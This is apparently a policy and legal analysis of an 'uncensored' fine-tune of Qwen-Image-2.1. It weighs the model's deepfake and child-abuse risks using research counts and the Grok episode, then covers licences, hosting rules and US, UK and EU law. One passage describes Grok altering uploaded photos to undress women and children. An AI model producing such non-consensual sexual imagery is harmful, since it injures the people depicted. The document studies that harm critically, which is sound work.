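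Deception is a serious problem for image models in general, but "uncensored" training probably adds little to it. A fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs contains nothing that a nudity filter would catch, and Alibaba's original model can presumably make one. The exceptions are sexual fakes meant to discredit or blackmail someone, and invented pictures of massacres or injuries. The violent pictures would matter here only if the Chatr Labs training images included violence.

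### Why editing matters most

A model that accepts only text prompts can depict a real person only if it learned that person's face in training, which mostly limits it to celebrities. To depict anyone else, a user would normally have to collect several photographs and train the model further. An editing model can start from one photograph. Most people have at least one photograph of themselves online, and their classmates, colleagues or former partners may have many more of them.

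The photograph also makes the result more convincing. It supplies the face and perhaps a recognisable room or school uniform, so a viewer may think the finished picture shows a real event.

The danger from the Chatr Labs release depends on whether its "uncensored" training affects image editing, which is unknown. If it affects only new pictures, the added danger to people who aren't famous is fairly small. If it affects editing too, then editing is probably the release's most harmful capability.

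A photographer with a consenting model may have lawful reasons to edit nude photographs. A hosted service could try to allow lawful work and prevent abuse by permitting nude pictures of invented adults but refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. This rule wouldn't prevent all abuse, but it would allow most adult art, though nobody can enforce it on a downloaded model.

### Evidence on downloadable models

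Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute did the most detailed count of deepfake models. They first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. There were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 each. Nearly all were versions of existing models trained to produce realistic pictures of particular people.

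Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Film and television actors accounted for 46, musicians for 25, performers in adult films for 14 and internet personalities for 13. Not everyone depicted was famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models also had a tag referring to Instagram, and one person depicted in these models had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

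A fairly small group made the models. The study found 2,804 uploaders, about half of whom had posted a single model, while one had posted 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, since tips across all the models totaled roughly $1,500.

In the second part, the researchers read the names and descriptions of the 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux versions and labelled them by hand. They found about 2,080 made to depict real people, 96% of them women. None of the descriptions they examined on Hugging Face mentioned the person's consent.

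These figures measure supply and interest, and are only an indirect measure of harm. A person can download a model several times or never use it, and one download can produce thousands of pictures. The study also counts any realistic picture of an identifiable person as a deepfake, including a fan's picture of an actor in a spacesuit. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and fewer than 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". These percentages probably understate sexual intent, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. The share of models that people used to make sexual pictures is unknown.

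The study ends in December 2024, before Alibaba released its first Qwen-Image editing model. The problem would be harder to measure this way now, because a good editing model can depict a person without a version made specifically for that person.

In September 2026, Open Measures, which tracks harmful material online, published *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*. It worked with the American Sunlight Project to search one technology board for 41 terms connected with AI images and found more than 36,000 matching posts between May 20 and September 8, about 320 a day. Discussion increased in late June and peaked in early August.

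The increase followed two events in May. The forum closed another board that had been a major source of non-consensual intimate images, and a US law against distributing them took full effect. Open Measures concluded that some users were learning to make such pictures privately instead. Most of the guides users shared linked to both commercial and open-source tools and included instructions for offline use, so it is unclear how much they relied on downloadable models. When the researchers added sexual terms to the search, activity often peaked at the same times as it did for AI images overall.

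That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The posts ranged from benign to malicious, and Open Measures attributed only part of the increase to people interested in sexual fakes. New models also prompt discussion on a technology board, whatever people plan to do with them. The figure of 36,000 is a count of posts, so it doesn't measure how many people took part, made pictures or were victims. If some users did move from requesting pictures to making them, closing one source of abuse may have increased demand for models that work offline.

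### The Grok episode

The largest known burst of sexualised AI pictures came from a hosted service, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, X users could post someone's photograph with a short request and have Grok alter it in public. They used it to undress women and children in photos.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok publicly posted about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. Its researchers based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million pictures Grok posted in that time, and sorted the sample with the help of AI (MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026)).

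The number for children, 23,338, is roughly 0.5% of 4.6 million, so it rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in sorting the pictures could widen that range. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the number is an estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the pictures may not have met the legal definition.

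The larger number, 3 million, needs even more care because the group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, along with people in sexual positions, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The researchers did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some of the images may therefore show invented people, or adults who asked for the picture. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 pictures in eleven days.

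X limited the feature to paying users on January 8 and 9 and restricted it further on January 14. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app continued to undress people in images after that. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block the service. The European Commission opened an investigation, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on its own investigation in October. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December.

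Hosting made the abuse worse in some ways. X users didn't have to find, download or understand a model, and the pictures appeared before an audience that often included the victim. But hosting also gave outsiders a company to pressure, records to investigate and a sample to study. X could change the feature for everyone within days, though it acted late and incompletely. If the same pictures had come from a downloaded model, nobody could have counted them, and the publisher could not have stopped them.

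### Sexual images of children

In the first half of 2026, Internet Watch Foundation analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the British legal definition of child sexual abuse material. They had found 4,512 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose to about 2.8 times the 2025 level. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, and most of the images showed girls or children aged seven to 13, Pandey reported. Some showed children under two (IWF).

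Part of that increase reflects an unusually low count in 2025. The foundation found 8,029 AI images and videos that year, including 3,440 videos. The total was 14% higher than in 2024, which implies about 7,000 that year. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports a 26,362% increase in videos, which implies only about 13 in 2024. If the definitions stayed the same, still images fell by roughly a third in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the foundation found nearly as many still images as in all of 2024. The long-term trend is therefore still upward, but less steep for still images than the latest comparison suggests.

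Many of the videos included real, recognisable children. The number of pictures is not the number of victims, since some creators make large sets showing the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, and they leave out anything that stays on a private computer.

Reports from children themselves are a more direct sign of harm. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service that helps children get intimate pictures taken down, received 420 reports about images the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. Many children presumably never find out about the fakes or never report them.

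The American figures look far more dramatic but are harder to interpret. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025. These are tips rather than separate images or victims, and many don't establish what part AI played, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Changes in how companies report may explain much of the increase.

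These British and American totals show that the problem is serious and probably growing. None of them separates hosted services from downloadable models, so they can't be used to determine how much of the problem comes from models like the one Chatr Labs describes.

### Does one more release add much?

Someone defending the release could argue that thousands of similar models already exist, so anyone determined to misuse one will do so anyway. This argument holds only if comparable models are already available and the new one is no better, is no easier to use, and reaches the same people.

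The claim about availability is mostly right. Hugging Face alone hosts thousands of models tagged "uncensored" or similar, though many are chatbots. Hawkins and colleagues found 619 Stable Diffusion and Flux versions with openly sexual names. Alibaba's own weights are also public, so someone else could make a similar version. But releasing a finished version still widens access, because most people who would use such a model would never train one.

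Quality is harder to judge because nobody has published a comparison with rival models. Qwen-Image-2.1 is newer than the models in the Oxford study, but it scored below an older Alibaba model on editing, and the Chatr Labs training may have made it better or worse. This part of the defence holds if its images of people are no more convincing than those from its rivals.

The best evidence that quality matters comes from the arrival of Flux in August 2024. Flux made better pictures than earlier open models and was easy to adapt. The number of new "Celebrity" models on Civitai jumped that month, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The hand-labelled versions also show a large difference between the two families:

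| Model family | Versions studied | Made to depict a real person | Openly sexual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 411 (4%) |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 208 (5%) |

Hawkins and colleagues think Flux made deepfakes considerably more accessible, whereas the "nothing new" argument implies it should have made little difference, because people already had Stable Diffusion and a large collection of deepfake models. The timing supports their view but doesn't prove it, because Civitai was growing anyway and some people who uploaded Flux versions would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion. The study also counted new models, and more models don't necessarily mean more victims. Chatr Labs' model would probably have a smaller effect than Flux, because it is an altered version of an existing model and Flux was a new base model.

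The Chatr Labs release might be slightly easier to use than existing versions. Alibaba's original model already generates and edits images, and third parties have released small builds of it. The Chatr Labs release would combine these features with sexual content in one download, which matters most to people with little technical skill.

Experienced users of deepfake models probably gain little from another one. But the Grok episode suggests that many other people will make abusive pictures if it takes almost no effort, though they may not look for other tools if it takes more. Downloading and running a model takes some effort, so this one should have a much smaller audience than Grok, but a website that runs it could reach the same casual users.

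A new model can add victims even if most of the people who misuse it would otherwise have used an older one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people use a new model to make sexual pictures of others, and 950 of them would have done so with an older model. If the other 50 target three people each, the release adds 150 victims. The 950 may also make more pictures than before, or more convincing ones. Nobody knows the real numbers for any model, and a weak or obscure release could easily attract no new misusers.

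The defence also weakens the case for publishing. If other models are just as good and as easy to find, artists can use those, and the release adds few benefits. If the model is a real improvement for artists, it may be an improvement for abusers as well. The two effects needn't be equal, since a publisher could improve drawings of invented adults without making it easier to alter photographs of real people. That would be a good reason to favour one kind of unrestricted model over another, but Chatr Labs advertises its model for both making and editing images.

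No known report links the Chatr Labs model to any misuse or benefit. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the model was released at most five weeks ago, searches have found almost nothing about it, and people could use it at home for art or abuse without anyone else knowing.

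## Licence, hosting rules and law

The licence for the 2025 Qwen-Image allowed almost any use. Alibaba switched to a research licence for Qwen-Image-2.1, and gen-ai.news reported that commercial users need a separate one. Chatr Labs therefore had fewer rights than if it had altered the older model.

### The Qwen research licence

The exact wording of the Qwen-Image-2.1 licence is unconfirmed, but its terms are probably similar to Alibaba's usual ones, which appear in two earlier versions. The first is Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), which uses Qwen's Chinese name. The second came with a small text model that Qwen (2024) tagged "qwen-research", the tag also used on the Turbo card. The second licence's clauses on ownership, trademarks, warranty and courts, shown in jklj077's *Update LICENSE*, match the 2023 text almost word for word.

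The 2023 licence lets anyone use, copy, alter and share the model for free, but only for "non-commercial" purposes, which it defines as research or evaluation. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. A student comparing how well two models draw hands is doing evaluation, but an illustrator who draws nudes for pleasure and gives them away isn't obviously doing either. Read literally, the licence doesn't cover most people who would want an uncensored image model.

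Anyone who shares an altered version has to include a copy of the licence, mark the changed files prominently, and keep a notice crediting Alibaba Cloud. They own their changes and can offer them on different terms, as long as they still comply with Alibaba's. Chatr Labs could therefore write its own licence for what it added, but it couldn't give users commercial rights to the underlying model.

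The licence allows use of Alibaba's product names only in required notices and customary descriptions of the model. Unsloth and abenzerps both put "Qwen-Image-2.1" in the names of their builds, which looks like customary description. "Qwen-Image-2.1 Uncensored Omni" is more doubtful, since Alibaba has its own Omni models and a reader could mistake this for one of them. A related Qwen licence from September 2024, catalogued by ScanCode LicenseDB, requires altered models to display "Built with Qwen". The terms for Qwen-Image-2.1 may include a similar rule.

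The 2023 licence requires users to obey the law, including export controls, and forbids them from using the model or its output to improve a rival large language model. It doesn't mention sexual or violent material. Under these terms, teaching the model to draw nudes would not be a breach, but selling access to the result would be. However, a licence written for an image model could well add restrictions on content.

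Most of the legal risk falls on users. Alibaba offers no warranty, and anyone who uses or distributes the model must cover Alibaba's costs if a third party sues over that use or distribution. Alibaba can end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to courts in Hangzhou under Chinese law, but that rule binds only people who accepted the licence, so someone depicted in a fake picture could still sue elsewhere.

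Alibaba's first Qwen-Image used Apache 2.0, whose terms the company summarises in *Why Open Weight?* The main differences are:

| Question | Apache 2.0 | 2023 research licence |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business use it? | Yes, without a fee | Only with a separate licence |
| Can anyone publish an altered version? | Yes | Yes, for research or evaluation |
| What must an altered version include? | The licence, existing notices and a statement of changes | Much the same |
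| Does it ban sexual content? | No | No |

Alibaba might also have trouble enforcing either licence. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, which come from an automated process. If it doesn't, Alibaba would have to rely on the licence as a contract. The 2023 text treats anyone who uses or distributes the model as having accepted its terms, but Alibaba would find that harder to argue against someone who downloaded an altered copy and never saw the terms.

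Chatr Labs' own licence is unknown, so it is unclear whether the release complies. Under terms like those of 2023, a free release for researchers could comply if each of the nine builds came with the licence, the notice and a record of the changes. A paid download or a subscription website would need Alibaba's permission, and free builds that advertise a paid product might need it too. Unsloth and abenzerps kept the "qwen-research" tag on their builds. If the Chatr Labs page carries an Apache 2.0 tag instead, the publisher has probably promised users rights it doesn't have.

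### What hosting sites allow

The site that hosts the Chatr Labs files is unconfirmed. Hugging Face and Civitai are the most likely, and their rules differ. The descriptions below are of the 2025 rules and may be out of date, since both sites revise their policies often.

Hugging Face allowed adult material but expected uploaders to label it as not suitable for all audiences. It prohibited sexual content that involved minors, was made without consent, or was used to harass someone. An uncensored model that can draw invented adults would not break those rules. Thousands of models carried the label "uncensored" or something similar in July 2026, so the label evidently doesn't lead to removal.

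Civitai also allowed adult material and banned sexual content involving minors. In May 2025 it banned all models and pictures, even innocent ones, made to depict real people. Payment firms had been putting pressure on the company, and it lost the ability to take card payments that month despite the ban. The ban covered the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, but not general models that can depict anyone from a single photograph.

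Enforcement at one site can push material to another. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, often under names that hid who they depicted. Hugging Face had already acted against one model in 2022, when it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a chatbot that its creator had trained on posts from a forum known for racist abuse. No public action against the Chatr Labs release has surfaced.

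These rules work best on models with an obvious purpose, such as one named after the actress it depicts. A moderator would have to test a general editing model or rely on its model card to know what it can be used for.

### The laws and their dates

| Rule | Main effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | Bans publishing intimate pictures, real or fake, without consent | May 19, 2025 |
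| US Take It Down Act, platform part | Requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request | May 19, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Requires documentation and a copyright policy | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, labelling | Requires marks on AI-generated pictures and disclosure of deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, ban on "nudification" | Bans some systems that make intimate pictures without consent or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
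| Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 66B (England and Wales) | Bans sharing intimate pictures, real or fake, without consent | January 31, 2024 |
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, sections 66E and 66F (England and Wales) | Bans creating fake intimate pictures of adults, or asking someone to, without consent | February 2026 |

**United States.** The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. It covers AI-made pictures that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For pictures of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the picture was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor.

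The act also requires websites and apps built around users' posts to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. It applies to pictures, so a site that hosts models might have to delete a sample image from a model's page but could leave the model online. The act doesn't punish people for making a picture they never publish or threaten to publish.

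**United Kingdom.** In England and Wales, creating the picture is now an offence even if it is never shared, so the law also applies to pictures made with models that run at home.

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying software made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In December 2025 the government also said it would ban nudification tools. It is unclear whether either measure had taken effect by December 2026, so the cases below rely mainly on older law.

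### The EU ban

The EU ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban began to apply on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

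Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out the new articles. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks either ban in one of two situations:

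- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The second situation matters most for general image models. The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to complaints. These safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, and the text lists open-source release as a factor to consider when correcting misuse. It doesn't explain what an open-source publisher should do after thousands of people have downloaded the files.

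A system meant to make intimate pictures of real people has to be distributed in a way that can reliably collect and prove their consent. A website operator could ask the person in the photograph to verify their identity. This isn't possible with an ordinary download, so a publisher who advertised a downloadable model for undressing people in photographs would have great difficulty complying.

The ban doesn't cover invented people, cartoonish pictures or physically impossible bodies. It also permits edits that don't increase nudity or change the sexual activity shown. For example, a photographer could use AI to replace the background of an existing nude.

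Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If Chatr Labs is a small company with a turnover of €1 million, its maximum fine would be €70,000, which might still close it down.

It is unclear whether the ban covers downloadable models. It applies to AI "systems", and the AI Act's original text says a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Nine files of weights might therefore count only as a model. The regulation's reference to open-source releases suggests lawmakers meant to cover at least some downloads, but a publisher could contest this.

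The Act also defines placing something on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the download is free, so a hobbyist might fall outside the definition. Evidence that Chatr Labs acted commercially would strengthen a case under the EU ban and also suggest a breach of Alibaba's licence.

Chatr Labs reportedly published the model in November, before the ban began. That probably doesn't protect it, since the Act's transitional rules for older systems make no exception for banned practices. Being based outside the EU wouldn't necessarily protect it either. INHOPE, a network of hotlines that handle reports of child abuse material, points out in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the Act can reach foreign providers who offer their systems in the EU. However, a fine could be hard to collect because the publisher has no known address.

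The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent, and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Does fine-tuning bring EU duties of its own?

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, an image model will usually count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. Someone who alters such a model takes on these duties only if the alteration took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

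A common estimate for training is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed. Suppose Qwen-Image-2.1, with its 7 billion parameters, went through as many examples as Qwen-Image-2.0, at least 12.2 billion. If every example were a small picture of 256 tokens, training would have taken about 1.3 × 10²³ calculations. Larger pictures would raise the total, so Alibaba's model probably counts as general-purpose.

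The threshold, a third of that low estimate, is about 4.4 × 10²². Ten passes through a million pictures of 4,096 tokens each would take about 1.7 × 10²¹, or about a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Chatr Labs therefore almost certainly did not have these duties, including the duty to publish a summary of its training data. The rule is based on computing power, not on whether an alteration made the model more dangerous.

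The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the documentation requirements, but the guidelines don't count a research-only licence as open-source. Alibaba would therefore have to produce more documentation for Qwen-Image-2.1 than for a similar model under Apache 2.0.

Separate labelling rules require providers of systems that generate pictures to mark the pictures in a form that software can detect. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. Qwen-Image-2.1 came out in September and the Chatr Labs version reportedly in November, so neither qualified for the extra time. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the lower figure applying to small companies.

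Marking is hard to guarantee on a user's own computer. If separate software adds the mark after the VAE produces the picture, the user can leave that software out. A developer can instead train the mark into the weights, but later fine-tuning may weaken it. The law requires robust marks only as far as is technically feasible, and it is unclear how much an open-weight publisher must do to comply. It is also unknown whether the Chatr Labs model marks its pictures.

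### A nude drawing of an invented adult

The laws above generally pose little risk to the user because they concern real people or children. The EU regulation explicitly excludes nude pictures that don't depict an identifiable person. Other laws can still apply to extreme material. American obscenity law, for example, covers some hard-core pornography but not ordinary nudity.

A site that hosts a generated picture can apply its own rules and may have to keep the picture away from children. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites that show pornography to check users' ages. If what Chatr Labs and Alibaba publish counts as an AI system, EU law would require them to ensure that its images are marked as AI-generated, even harmless drawings.

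An invented face can resemble a real one by chance. The EU ban on use doesn't cover accidental pictures, and the English offence requires the person to create the image intentionally. Someone who notices the resemblance and then publishes the drawing as a picture of that person is in a much weaker legal position. But a drawing that looks like a drawing may not meet either the American or the EU test for realism.

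### An edited photograph of a real adult

If a man uses a downloaded model to turn a photograph of a clothed colleague into a realistic nude without her consent, he commits an offence under English law when he makes the picture. Under the US act, he commits one only if he publishes it or threatens to, although some state laws may go further.

In the EU, the AI Act probably doesn't apply to someone who uses the model privately, because its rules on use cover "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. That leaves private users to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent and then sharing them publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 14, 2027 to comply. The directive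 doesn't require them to ban pictures that stay private.

If he posts the picture on a social network, his colleague can have it taken down within 48 hours under the American removal duty, but that duty gives her no claim against the site that hosts the model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. A banned AI system might count as illegal content, though no court appears to have decided this. If it does, a complaint to the hosting site would be more effective than one to an untraceable publisher.

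Chatr Labs' legal position depends on facts that testing could establish. If its training added nudity and the model can apply it to uploaded photographs, nude pictures of real people are a foreseeable result, and users can make them without modifying the model. The company would then have to point to adequate safeguards, and none are known. If the "uncensored" training affects only new pictures of invented people, and the model edits photographs no more explicitly than Alibaba's, the company's defence would be stronger. Safeguards could still matter, because a model may have learned the faces of celebrities.

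Alibaba has a better defence. It apparently filtered sexual material out of its training data, a safeguard listed in the regulation, and fine-tuning on a million images is presumably a significant technical change. The defence would fail if the original model could readily undress people in photographs. No one has published a test of this.

### A sexual image of a child

The laws agree most on sexual images of children. In the UK, making, sharing or possessing a realistic sexual image of a child is a crime, whether the image is a photograph or computer-generated. Making or sharing one carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Possessing drawings and other unrealistic sexual images of children is a separate offence. US law bans sexual images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real minor, or that have been altered to show an identifiable minor. US obscenity law can also cover drawings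 and images of invented children.

US law is unsettled on whether people can be prosecuted for privately possessing obscene AI-generated images of children who don't exist. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed such a charge against a defendant who had allegedly made the images with Stable Diffusion, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the other charges proceed, including one for producing the images, and the government appealed the dismissal. The ruling doesn't protect people who possess such images of real children, or who produce or distribute either kind.

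An American host that becomes aware of apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In practice, this duty covers pictures on the host's own servers.

The EU ban applies to Chatr Labs in the same two situations as before, except that consent is irrelevant and the child doesn't have to be identifiable. Anyone publishing a model that can draw both children and explicit sexual scenes would need evidence that its safeguards stop it from combining the two. Stability AI faced this problem in 2022. The regulation allows for authorised testing, but the defence depends on national law, so a publisher can't assume it may run the tests itself.

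INHOPE reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to update the EU directive on child sexual abuse. The new text covers AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce abuse material. It still needs formal adoption, and member states then need time to write it into national law.

Like the British bill, the new text appears to target specialised tools. It would probably not cover a general model trained on lawful pictures of adults, even if some users abused it. That would change if a publisher had chosen training images or written advertising with children in mind. Keeping abuse images in a training set is already a serious crime in all three jurisdictions, whatever the finished model is for. Nothing suggests that Chatr Labs did any of this. Alibaba's legal exposure again depends on what its original model can produce unmodified.

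### A false picture of a politician

The laws on intimate images do not cover a realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs. The user's main risk is a defamation claim, in which the politician would have to show that viewers took the picture as fact. In the UK, knowingly sending a false message is an offence if the sender intends it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm. UK election law also bans some false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct.

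The EU's AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The duty would apply to a campaign group or an advertising agency, but a person posting for private reasons is probably exempt. For satire and art, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

Many US states restrict deepfakes close to elections, but the First Amendment limits how far they can go. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws, one restricting deceptive election material and the other requiring large platforms to remove it. US platforms also have broad protection from claims over what their users post, so the host would seldom be liable there. In the EU, very large platforms must have a sensible system for assessing and reducing risks to elections, but they don't have to remove every fake.

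Chatr Labs and Alibaba would have few duties apart from marking images as AI-generated. Their positions would be almost the same, because a model can draw handcuffs without "uncensored" training. A detectable mark could help a newspaper or social network identify the picture as AI-generated, but a missing mark wouldn't show that the picture was real.

A sexual picture of the same politician would make the laws on intimate images relevant again. In the United States, the person who published it might argue that the picture concerned a matter of public interest. That argument seems weak for a realistic fake presented as genuine. It seems stronger for an obvious caricature, but the act's test for realism would probably exclude a caricature anyway.
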